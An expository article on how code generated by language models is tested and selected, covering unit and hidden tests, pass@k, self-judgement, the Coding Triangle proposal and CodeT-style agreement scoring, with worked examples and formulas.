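# Using a model's own judgement to select correct code: self-verification, self-improvement loops and their limits

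## How code is generated, tested and chosen

Large language models write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same request sent twice usually gives two different programs, and one may work when the other doesn't. Developers use this variation by having the model write many programs for a task, called candidates, then submitting one and discarding the rest. This succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and a correct one is chosen. In much recent research, the model itself chooses the candidate, and in some of that research it is then trained on the programs it chose.

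### Unit tests and edge cases

Unlike most other things a model writes, code can be checked by running it. A unit test is an input paired with the output a correct program should give, called the expected output. A computer runs the program on the input and compares the result with the expected output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for judging code this way rather than by its similarity to a reference solution, because many differently written programs do the same job. Their paper introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

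Seven or eight tests can miss a good deal. Take the task "count the values that are at most n", and two programs for it:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, n):
    return sum(x <= n for x in xs)   # correct

def count_below(xs, n):
    return sum(x < n for x in xs)    # takes "at most" to mean "below"
```

| List | n | Correct program | Program that counts values below n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
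| 3, 4, 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The programs give different results only when the list contains n. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained this misreading into a small model to see whether later training would remove it.

The first row of the table is an edge case, an unusual or boundary input on which a nearly correct program fails. Careless testing rarely includes such inputs. If a tester draws four list values and n at random from the numbers 1 to 100, the list contains n about 4% of the time, and ten such tests all miss the mistake roughly two times in three.

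The same thing happens in professional software. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the code sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The project's own test tried only a text password, so 25 patches (proposed changes to existing code) passed even though they didn't convert the password to text.

### Hidden tests

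Code can pass every test its author has seen and still fail on other inputs. Evaluators therefore use hidden tests, which are trusted tests that the model does not see, to decide whether its code counts as correct. Programming contests have long done the same. On the contest site Codeforces, each problem page shows a few sample tests while the official ones stay private. *When Elo Lies* (2026) points out that a program that passes the samples may still fail on corner cases or extreme inputs.

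SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, applies the idea to repairs. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass all the hidden tests. Some of these fail on the old code and check whether the patch solves the issue. Others already pass on the old code and guard against a patch that breaks something else.

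Even trusted hidden tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code. Yu and colleagues built stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones; 2,184 (19.78%) failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark, in which reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%. One test imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so it rejects a correct repair that uses a different name. The auditors had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. Such benchmarks count code as correct if it passes their tests, so a difference of a few points between scores may come from flaws in the tests.

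### Why a correct candidate is not enough

The usual measure of what a batch of candidates contains is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number N of programs, count the c that pass the tests, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes the N programs were sampled independently for the same request.

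Suppose a model writes ten programs for the "at most n" task. Two are correct, and the other eight count the values below n. A program picked at random is correct with probability 0.2. Of the 252 possible sets of five, 56 contain no correct program, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. But the user needs one program, and a random pick from the five is still correct with probability 0.2.

A plausible rule for choosing a program can do worse than chance here. Suppose each of the five programs is run on 3, 5, 5, 8 with n = 5, and the user gets one that returns the most common result. At most two of the programs can return 3, so 1 is always the most common result and the user gets a wrong program every time.

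Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and submitting the one that a selection rule ranks highest (this n is unrelated to the n in the task). Its accuracy cannot exceed the share of tasks on which at least one of the n candidates is correct, and how close it gets to that limit depends on the rule. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, but if a judge gives all four the top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

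Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove that the two requirements are separate. They construct tasks on which almost every candidate is correct but the selector has no information about which ones are wrong. Drawing more candidates doesn't add this information, which has to come from another source, such as running the code or a reviewer who knows something about the task.

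A model can write a correct program without submitting it. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) generated ten candidates per task with the open model Qwen3-235B on BigCodeBenchHard, a set of difficult Python problems. A randomly picked candidate was correct on 27.4% of the tasks, while 46.4% of the tasks had at least one correct candidate. Selection can recover anywhere from a small part of such a gap to most of it. Chen and colleagues chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, as assigned by the model. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a coding agent (a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own) that checked its patches with tests it had written. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a critic that can reject candidates and a comparator that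 votes between pairs.

| Work | Tasks | Candidates | One try | After selection | Some candidate correct | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HumanEval | 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
| Mohsin and colleagues | 270 SWE-bench Verified issues | 8 | 31.9% | 33.5% | 46.7% | 11% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

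The last column shows that good selection is not automatic, but that it can work without the hidden tests. The models and batch sizes differ, so the column does not show which of the three rules is best.

### Three sources of a verdict

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) ranks selectors from a model that only reads the candidates, through model-generated tests, to public tests, with the official evaluator as the upper limit. These levels correspond to three possible sources of a verdict on a program.

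The easiest signal to obtain for choosing among candidate programs is the model's own opinion. A system can ask the model which candidate is correct, or use the probability the model assigned to each, without running any code. Self-judgement is a model's verdict on its own output, made without trusted tests or a reference answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that a comparator that prefers the correct candidate only slightly more often than chance becomes reliable when many of its votes are combined by majority. This result requires the votes to be independent and, for every pair, more likely to favour the correct candidate. If the model misreads "at most" as "below", its votes tend to favour the wrong program, and adding votes makes the wrong choice more likely.

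Another way to judge the candidates is to run them against tests that the model wrote and record which candidates pass which tests in a table called the execution matrix. This shows how the code actually behaves, but the tests themselves may be wrong. Inputs are easier to write than expected outputs, because to state the output the model has to solve the task for that input, and it can fail. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the input-output pairs models write directly for contest problems are incorrect.

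The expected outputs in trusted tests come from a contest judge, a project's maintainers or a program already known to be correct. For most everyday requests, nobody has written such tests in advance, which is why the other two sources attract so much interest.

Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should do. Suppose the task is to count the numbers in a list that are at most n, and a model misreads "at most" as "less than". If the model writes a test with the list 3, 5, 5, 8, n = 5 and the expected output 1, a program with the same mistake passes and a correct one fails, even though the computer runs both without error. The correct output, 3, can come only from a correct reading of the task description or from someone who knows what the user wanted.

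Menet and colleagues measured this limit. They had Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, once with feedback from the benchmark's trusted tests and once with feedback from tests the model wrote. Final accuracy with trusted tests was 30.7 percentage points higher on BigCodeBenchHard and 16.1 points higher on a set of quantum-programming tasks. The difference was about zero on a set of LeetCode puzzles, which usually include worked examples in the task text. The researchers attribute the gap to ambiguous task descriptions, which running code cannot resolve. When they added examples to the quantum tasks, the gain from revising with self-written tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. However, the added text described the trusted tests and so gave away part of the answer, which weakens this result as evidence for their explanation.

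### From choosing code to training on it

A signal that selects programs can also train the model that wrote them. In fine-tuning on kept samples, the model answers many tasks several times, a filter keeps the answers that the signal marks as correct, and further training makes similar answers more probable. Chauhan and colleagues take eight answers per task, keep the tasks on which between one and seven match the answer key, train on up to two matching answers for each, and start the next round with the trained model. Reinforcement learning replaces the filter with a number, the reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, and each program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then favours programs according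 to their score, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 programs in a group of 16 pass, each of those scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If none passes, all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Li and colleagues tested a possible remedy, partial credit for the fraction of tests passed, and found that it did not reliably improve the final model. Partial credit can reward wrong programs. For example, a program that should count values up to and including n, but counts only those below n, still earns 0.9 if only one test in ten has n in the list.

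The source of a verdict on code matters more in training than in selection, because training on a wrong verdict changes the model. Mohsin and colleagues used trusted tests to score their agent's patches and to check the tests it wrote. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the share of issues solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, and the share solved by the selected patch rose from 33.5% to 50.5%. Training the same way on self-written tests that expect 1 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8 would make the model repeat that misreading more often. The benefit of training on self-chosen answers therefore depends on how much a model's own filtering improves the accuracy of its outputs, which is called the generation-verification gap.

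Researchers disagree about how far a model can judge its own code. Some think that agreement among a model's own programs and tests is enough to select correct code. Others think that training on such agreement makes the model better at writing both. Still others, including Sion and April (2026) in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, think that a check is reliable only if it is independent of whatever produced the code.

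## The proposal to align a model's analysis, code and test cases

If a model judges programs better than it writes them, or finds edge cases better than it handles them, the stronger skill could in principle correct the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues built a proposal on this idea. They start from how people solve contest problems, which is by working out an approach, writing the program and then testing it on awkward inputs. They call these three skills the Coding Triangle, and in mid-2025 they measured how well four models performed each one and how the skills affect one another. They concluded that a model might improve itself by repeatedly making its analysis, code and test cases consistent with one another.

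### The three skills and their scores

The problems come from the Beginner Contests of AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, and are labelled by letter from the easy A to the much harder F. The researchers report using 200 problems, taken from problems A to F of contests 175 to 374. That range covers 200 contests, so they probably mean 200 problems at each level.

Two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are general-purpose. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B specialises in code, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. All four are far behind the models of late 2026, so their scores reflect the state of the field in mid-2025. Each score is the share of problems the model succeeds on.

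| Skill | What the model writes | When it succeeds on a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | An explanation in words of how to solve the problem (contest sites call this an editorial) | o3-mini, an OpenAI model, compares it with the official explanation and finds the method correct and fast enough |
| Code | One C++ program | The program passes every public official test |
| Test cases | A Python script that generates 50 inputs | The inputs expose every human submission that the official tests reject |

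For the test-case score, the model supplies only the inputs, and the official solution supplies the expected outputs. The score therefore measures skill at finding edge cases, but not the harder skill of working out the right answer for each one. It is also all or nothing. If people submitted 40 wrong programs for a problem and the model's inputs expose only 39, the model gets no credit for that problem. The analysis score is the least objective of the three, because it depends on another model's judgement.

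### Signs that the skills share the same errors

Zhang and colleagues call a model self-consistent when its analysis, code and tests reflect the same understanding of a problem, whether or not that understanding is right. Their first evidence comes from wrong programs. For each problem they recorded how every program did on every official test, with +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and left out the programs that passed everything. They then computed the cosine similarity between the records of each pair. If there are T tests and two programs get different results on d of them, the similarity is

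$$\text{sim} = \frac{(T-d)-d}{T} = 1 - \frac{2d}{T}$$

Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, meaning they differed on fewer than one test in ten. Pairs from the same model were even more similar, while human submissions were much less alike. The researchers concluded that drawing more candidates from a model mostly repeats the same mistakes.

The similarity score somewhat overstates how far two programs share mistakes. Suppose two programs each fail four of 100 tests, with no failed test in common. They differ on only eight tests, so their similarity is still 0.84. A high score is good evidence of a shared mistake only when the programs fail many tests.

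A second measure avoids this difficulty by counting the distinct pass-and-fail patterns among the wrong programs for each problem. Human submissions showed clearly more patterns than model programs, though a larger pool of programs would also produce more patterns. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by much the same group, plotted error patterns in two dimensions and found the models' errors tightly clustered and the human ones widely scattered. It also found that test sets built mainly from model output miss bugs in human code far more often than bugs in model code. The combined evidence that models err in a narrower range of ways than people is fairly strong, though the 0.8 figure alone would not establish it.

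Next, the researchers gave each model its own written analysis and asked it to write the program again. This did not markedly improve the results, and a flawed analysis could make the code worse. The official analysis helped much more, especially on hard problems. With it, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B solved similar shares of the harder problems, which suggests that they had differed in understanding the problem rather than in writing the code. On easy problems, even the official analysis helped these two models little, presumably because they already knew what to do and made mistakes in the details.

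The third result matters most for selecting code with self-written tests. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' pass rates on the official tests with their pass rates on two kinds of test that the models had helped to make. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its pass rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than on the official tests. When the model generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the pass rate was at most 5 points higher. On some level-F problems that a model never solved, its programs still passed all of its own tests.

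We can't attribute the whole 35-point difference between 40 and 5 to wrong expected outputs, because the two figures are maxima that may come from different models or levels, and the inputs also differed. Weak inputs clearly played a part. When Ma and colleagues had models write 50 complete tests per problem, the valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong human submissions, and they caught every one on fewer than 10% of the problems. Still, we would expect such a large difference between the two kinds of test if a model often makes the same mistake in a program and in the expected output, as in the misreading of "at most n".

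However, some self-written tests exposed errors in the same model's code, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that such tests are still of some use.

### Signs that the skills come apart

A model can improve itself by aligning its analysis, code and test cases only if they sometimes fail on different problems, because otherwise none of them could correct another.

Scores for both analysis and code fell as problems got harder, with analysis scoring up to 20 points higher than code. The difference was largest on problems of medium difficulty, where models often described a correct method but failed to implement it. QwQ-32B did this too, despite its long reasoning.

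Unlike the other two scores, the test-case score dipped at levels C and D and then recovered at E and F, and on the hardest problems it could exceed both of them. Zhang and colleagues think that C and D have the most edge cases, while E and F are hard mainly because they require the right algorithm. The scoring rule probably contributes too, because the official solution supplies the expected outputs, so a model can score well on test cases for a problem it cannot solve. And if most wrong submissions to a hard problem use an unsuitable algorithm, ordinary inputs may be enough to expose them.

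Official explanations had helped the models write code but did little for their test cases. A correct human-written program improved the test cases markedly, most of all at levels E and F. The researchers think this is because edge cases depend on details that a summary leaves out. An explanation of the "at most n" task might describe only how the program goes through the list and counts. The program itself contains the comparison `x <= n`, which suggests trying a list that contains n.

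How much a human solution helps seems to depend on how the model uses it. In the companion study, Ma and colleagues measured the share of AtCoder problems on which the model's tests caught every known wrong submission. Adding simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, raised that share from 11.3% to 15.1% when the model wrote complete tests, and from 23.4% to 28.0% when it generated the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs. These gains are modest, though more elaborate procedures for building tests from verified solutions do better.

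Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested self-judgement by showing DeepSeek-V3 a problem and a program and asking it to judge, without running the code, whether the program was correct. Its accuracy on human-written programs fell steadily as problems got harder, but its accuracy on its own programs fell at first and then rose again on the hardest problems. QwQ-32B showed a weaker rise, which the researchers attributed to the checking it already does while reasoning. They concluded that a model can recognise many of its own failures on problems it can't solve, and compared this to a person who is sure of success on easy tasks, sure of failure on very hard ones and uncertain in between.

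### The proposed loop

From these differences Zhang and colleagues derive their proposal, which takes up only a few sentences of the paper. The model would use its own judgement to pick out correct programs, and use correct programs to find better edge cases. Repeating this would bring the three skills into line and gradually make their errors less correlated. The paper leaves the details open, including whether the alignment would happen through training or through repeated prompting. A concrete version might go like this:

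1. The model writes several candidates for a task and judges each one.
2. It studies a candidate that it judged correct and writes inputs that a slightly different program would get wrong.
3. It runs the accepted candidate on these inputs to get expected outputs, and uses the resulting tests to reject other candidates.
4. It corrects its analysis in the light of the failures, or trains on the programs that survive, and starts again.

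Zhang and colleagues tested some steps of this loop separately, but did not run it or any other loop. They tested an easier version of the second step, in which human solutions known to be correct improved the models' test cases. The loop would instead use programs that only the model has judged to be correct.

The difference is serious because finding better edge cases can make selection worse. Suppose the model accepts the program that counts only values below n. Studying its comparison, `x < n`, may well lead the model to test a list that contains n, which is the right edge case. But the accepted program then gives the wrong expected output for that list, so the new test rejects every correct candidate. The loop can work only if the verdicts in the first step are good, and the rise in accuracy on the hardest problems is the main evidence that they might be.

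### Why accuracy on hard problems can mislead

If a model writes 100 programs for very hard problems and only 5 are correct, a judge that always answers "wrong" is right about the other 95. It reaches 95% accuracy without looking at the code, but it never accepts a program, so it gives the loop no programs to use. A judge that accepts 80% of correct programs and rejects 80% of wrong ones gets 4 + 76 = 80 verdicts right. It is plainly the better judge, although its accuracy is 15 points lower.

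A judge that detects only how hard a problem is can produce the whole pattern of a fall followed by a rise. It accepts every program if the model usually solves problems of that difficulty and rejects every program if the model usually fails at them.

| Correct programs | The judge's verdict on all of them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | correct | 95% |
| 80% | correct | 80% |
| 50% | either | 50% |
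| 20% | wrong | 80% |
| 5% | wrong | 95% |

This judge never distinguishes a correct program from a wrong one for the same problem. A user could still rely on its judgements to decide when to look for help, but not to choose among candidates. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with human confidence fits this judge rather well, because a person who expects to fail at a hard task may have no idea where the mistake is.

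Other results in the study are mixed. On the hard problems, which Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could rarely solve, most of DeepSeek-V3's correct verdicts on those two models' programs were rejections, as would be expected when a high share of the programs are wrong. But DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to accept its own programs than those of QwQ-32B, so it did not simply judge every program wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), however, reports that five models often rejected code that met its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

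QwQ-32B judged official tests with an accuracy of up to 90%, but this does not show that it can recognise wrong tests. Official tests are all correct, so a judge that accepts everything would score 100%. On tests that the models had written themselves, most misjudgements were wrong tests accepted as correct, the kind of error that would do most harm in the loop.

A fairer test would report two numbers, the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, a, and the share of wrong programs that it rejects, r. Their average is the balanced accuracy:

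$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a + r}{2}$$

The judge that always answers "wrong" has a = 0 and r = 1, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The judge with 80% on both a and r scores 80% whatever the mix of correct and incorrect programs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for language-model judges in general and show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 model responses broke a safety rule. One judge found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while a second found 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

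The test would also need enough correct programs. With only five, a single verdict changes a by 20 points. If 5% of programs are correct, collecting 100 correct ones means sampling about 2,000. The correct and wrong programs should come from the same problems, in equal numbers where possible, so that the judge can't score better just by recognising which problems are hard.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran a test of roughly this design on mathematics, knowledge and language problems. They drew 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models and kept four correct and four wrong ones where possible. As problems got harder, judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, but there was no clear trend in how well they rejected wrong ones. These were not coding tasks, and the judges assessed other models' answers as well as their own, so the result doesn't refute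 Zhang and colleagues, but it makes the mix of correct and wrong programs a likelier explanation for the rise. For code, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured balanced accuracies between 57% and 74% for two open models judging their own programs.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest why hard problems are difficult to judge. A judge tends to work out its own answer and compare it with the one it is given. On hard problems its own answer is often wrong, which leads it to reject a correct one. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. This is a problem for the proposed loop, because correct programs for hard problems are rare and are the most important ones to keep.

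Even a good balanced accuracy may not be enough. What matters to the loop is how many of the accepted programs are correct, which is called precision and depends on the share p of programs that were correct to begin with:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

If 5% of the model's programs are correct (p = 5%) and the judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong programs, it accepts 4 correct programs and 19 wrong ones out of 100. Only 17% of the programs it accepts are then correct. To raise that share to half, the judge would have to reject about 96% of the wrong programs while still accepting 80% of the correct ones. On problems that the model solves half the time, 80% of the programs that the original judge accepts are correct. If the loop works at all, it should therefore work best on problems of medium difficulty, where Zhang and colleagues found self-judgement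 least accurate.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the precision minus the share of answers that were correct before judging. In the example, the gain is 12 points, from 5% to 17%. They measured it for a range of models on nine benchmarks, none in coding, and found the smallest gains when models judged their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging themselves, and they more often accepted their own wrong answers. The gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family.

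### Mixing models

Zhang and colleagues also found that wrong programs from several models showed more distinct failure patterns than wrong programs from any one of them, so different models make partly different mistakes. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote better code when given written analyses from other models, and it did almost as well with analyses from reasoning models as with the official analysis. This gain was larger than any model got from its own analysis, though it probably came as much from the other models' greater skill as from their making different mistakes.

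Merging test inputs from DeepSeek-V3 with those from another model also raised the test-case score considerably. Some of this gain comes from doubling the number of inputs from 50 to 100, because when the expected outputs are correct, extra inputs can only expose more wrong programs. A fair comparison would test the merged inputs against 100 from DeepSeek-V3 alone.

An argument by Ma and colleagues suggests that the merged set would still win. Inputs from one source tend to expose the same errors, so n of them are worth fewer than n independent ones. If the average correlation between their successes is ρ, they are worth roughly

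$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent inputs. With ρ = 0.1, 50 inputs are worth about 8.5 and 100 are worth about 9.2, and no number of further inputs from that source would be worth more than 10. A second source whose inputs expose different errors is not bound by this limit. In their experiments with randomly generated inputs, the share of wrong programs caught did level off well short of 100%.

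More varied candidates also need a selection rule. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled programs from ten fairly small models on three benchmarks. A perfect selector could have solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. Rules that favoured the programs most similar to the rest did badly, because several models often produced the same wrong solution. A rule that favoured dissimilar programs realised up to 95% of the pool's potential, but it picks several programs per problem, so identifying the correct one still requires a trusted test or a reviewer.

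## The case for choosing code by agreement with self-written tests

A rule that picks one program without trusted tests must rely on what the model has written. Some researchers think this evidence is often good enough, because a task usually has one correct behaviour and many wrong ones. Suppose a model writes ten programs, three of them correct and seven wrong in seven different ways. On a suitable input, the three correct programs return the same output and the other seven each return a different one, so the largest group is correct even though most of the programs are wrong. If the model also writes tests, agreement between programs and tests can provide similar evidence. Correct programs pass the correct tests, while a program with an error that the others don't share should pass few tests and agree with few other programs.

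### How CodeT scores programs and tests together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a selection rule in *CodeT*. They had a model write a batch of programs, then prompted the same model for tests with the function's header, an empty body, a comment about checking the function and the word `assert`, which begins a test in Python. For each HumanEval problem, they sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests. They removed the worked examples from the task descriptions so that the model couldn't copy trusted tests from them.

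Running every program on every test fills in the execution matrix, which has a row for each program and a column for each test. The passes in a row add up to the program's pass count, and the passes in a column add up to the test's. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group:

$$\text{score} = (\text{programs in the group}) \times (\text{tests they pass})$$

It then submits any program from the group with the highest score.

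Suppose a model has written five programs for the "at most n" task. Three are correct, and two count only the values below n. The model has also written four tests with n = 5, one of which has a wrong expected output.

| List | Expected output | 3 correct programs | 2 programs that count values below n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1 | pass | pass |
| 3, 5, 5, 8 | 3 | pass | fail |
| 5 | 1 | pass | fail |
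| 2, 5 | 1 (should be 2) | fail | pass |

The correct group scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the other scores 2 × 2 = 4, so CodeT submits a correct program despite the wrong test.

Pass counts alone can rank the wrong programs first, although they would have been enough in the previous example. One HumanEval task asks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly accepted a number equal to the threshold but passed 226 of the model's tests, while the group of 61 correct programs passed 218. Multiplying each pass count by the size of its group reverses the order, with 13,298 for the correct group and 6,780 for the other.

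With the strongest of the five models Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by one submitted program from 47.0% to 65.8%. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the share rose from 58.1% to 67.7%. The gains in percentage points were smaller on contest problems, where the share rose from 1.8% to 2.2% on the hardest part of one collection and from 0.7% to 2.1% on another.

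Better tests seem to help a great deal. InCoder, a weaker model, solved 34.4% of MBPP with its own tests and 50.3% with tests from the strongest model, choosing from the same InCoder programs both times. Generating tests also takes a lot of compute, especially for long problems. For this reason, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) cut the requests for tests from 100 per problem to 20 when it used CodeT as a baseline on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

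### When the programs and the tests share a mistake

CodeT assumes that the model produces its programs and tests independently and at random, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike by chance. The second assumption fails when the model misreads the problem in the same way across several programs.

Suppose four of the five programs count the values below n, and the model makes the same mistake when it works out each expected output. The lists stay the same, but the expected outputs become 1, 1, 0 and 1. The four wrong programs pass every test and score 4 × 4 = 16. The correct program passes only the first test and scores 1 × 1 = 1, so CodeT submits a wrong program.

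The mistake cannot be detected from the matrix alone. If the user had asked for the number of values *below* n, the same programs and tests would have produced the same passes and failures, and CodeT's choice would have been right.

*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) proves a general limit on code selection by constructing two situations that no rule can tell apart using only the matrix of test passes and failures. In one example, the first situation has two correct tests, 96% of programs are correct, and a wrong program passes each test half the time. In the second, both tests are wrong, only about 1% of programs are correct, and a wrong program passes each test about 99% of the time. In each situation, 97% of programs pass both tests, and each of the other three pass/fail patterns appears in 1% of programs. For any rule that uses only the matrix, the success rates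 in the two situations add up to at most 99%, so no such rule can guarantee even a 50% success rate in both. The usual prior assumptions make the second situation very unlikely. That is reasonable for many tasks, but it is an assumption about the model's errors that the matrix can't confirm.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found such failures with one of their smaller models. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the batch contained a correct program but CodeT did not rank it first. They attributed about a fifth of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import lines, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. In one ambiguous task, the program had to add the first and last values in a list. CodeT ranked four programs that added up the whole list above three that added only those two values.

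They call a test "toxic" if the reference solution fails it but at least one of the model's programs passes it. The test with the list 2, 5 and the expected output 1 is toxic because it gives a point to programs that count values below n. A wrong test that no program passes doesn't do this harm, because every program loses the same point.

### How many of the tests must be correct

The simplest rule of this family submits the program with the highest pass count, and a short calculation gives the quality of tests that it needs. Let r be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. Assume that a correct program passes exactly the correct tests. On average, a correct program then passes a share r of the tests, and a wrong program passes

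$$ra + (1-r)b$$

The correct program comes out ahead, on average, when r is larger than this expression. Collecting the terms in r gives r(1 − a + b) > b, and therefore

$$r > \frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

| a | b | Share of tests that must be correct | Passes by a correct program, if 40 of 100 tests are correct | Passes by a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | more than 0.20 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | more than 0.57 | 40 | 52 |

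As the upper row shows, the rule can choose correctly even when most tests are wrong. It tolerates fewer wrong tests when b is high, that is, when wrong programs and wrong tests tend to make the same mistake. If b were 0, any positive share of correct tests would be enough, provided that wrong programs failed some of them. At b = 1, where a wrong program passes every wrong test, the threshold is 1/(2 − a), so at least half of the tests must be correct, no matter how often the correct ones catch the mistake.

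Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, derive the same threshold in an appendix, writing ε₁ for a and ε₂ for b. They derive another for the reverse problem of using programs to judge tests. If a share p of the programs is correct, a random program passes a correct test with probability p + (1 − p)a and a wrong test with probability (1 − p)b. Correct tests therefore collect more passes when

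$$p > \frac{b-a}{1+b-a}$$

In both rows of the table b is smaller than a, so the right-hand side is negative and any share of correct programs is enough. The condition matters only when wrong programs pass wrong tests more often than they pass correct tests. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for example, at least a third of the programs would have to be correct. Programs can therefore be good enough to evaluate the tests before the tests are good enough to evaluate programs, and CoSPlay uses this.

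These thresholds concern averages, and a wrong program can still get lucky when there are few tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, give a lower bound on how often the highest pass count belongs to a correct program. If correct programs pass a share of the tests that is larger by D, and there are m independent tests and w wrong programs, the probability is at least

$$1 - w\,e^{-mD^2/2}$$

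If the correct program leads by ten percentage points and there are eight wrong programs, the bound guarantees a success rate of about 95% with 1,000 tests but gives no useful guarantee with 100. The true success rate may be higher. However, tests from one model are not independent, so the bound may not hold for them. Below the threshold, the wrong programs lead, and adding tests makes a wrong choice more likely.

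### Giving the tests different weights

Menet and colleagues show that pass counts and agreement among programs can both estimate the probability that a program is correct. Several researchers have tried to get a better estimate from the same matrix of test results.

Sun and colleagues observe that a test needn't be correct to be useful, as long as it helps to separate correct programs from wrong ones. They measure a test's usefulness as the share of correct programs that pass it minus the share of wrong programs that do. The test is informative if this difference is positive, uninformative if it is zero, and misleading if it is negative. Under the assumptions of the threshold calculation, the difference is 1 − a for a correct test and −b for a wrong one, and the threshold is where the average difference over all the tests is zero.

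Computing these differences requires knowing which programs are correct, so the method estimates them by leaving out each test in turn. It ranks the programs by the remaining tests and checks whether those that pass the left-out test rank higher than those that fail it. If they do, the method gives that test more weight, and if they rank lower, it gives the test little or none. The experiments used programs and tests from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem.

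| Benchmark | Random program | Highest pass count | CodeT | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.4% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 84.2% |
| HumanEval+ (stricter hidden tests) | 58.8% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 74.4% |
| MBPP | 66.8% | 68.6% | 71.9% | 72.4% |

The weights give the best result on all three benchmarks, though the settings differed slightly between benchmarks, which may make the weights look slightly better than they are. Neither of the simpler rules is reliably better than the other.

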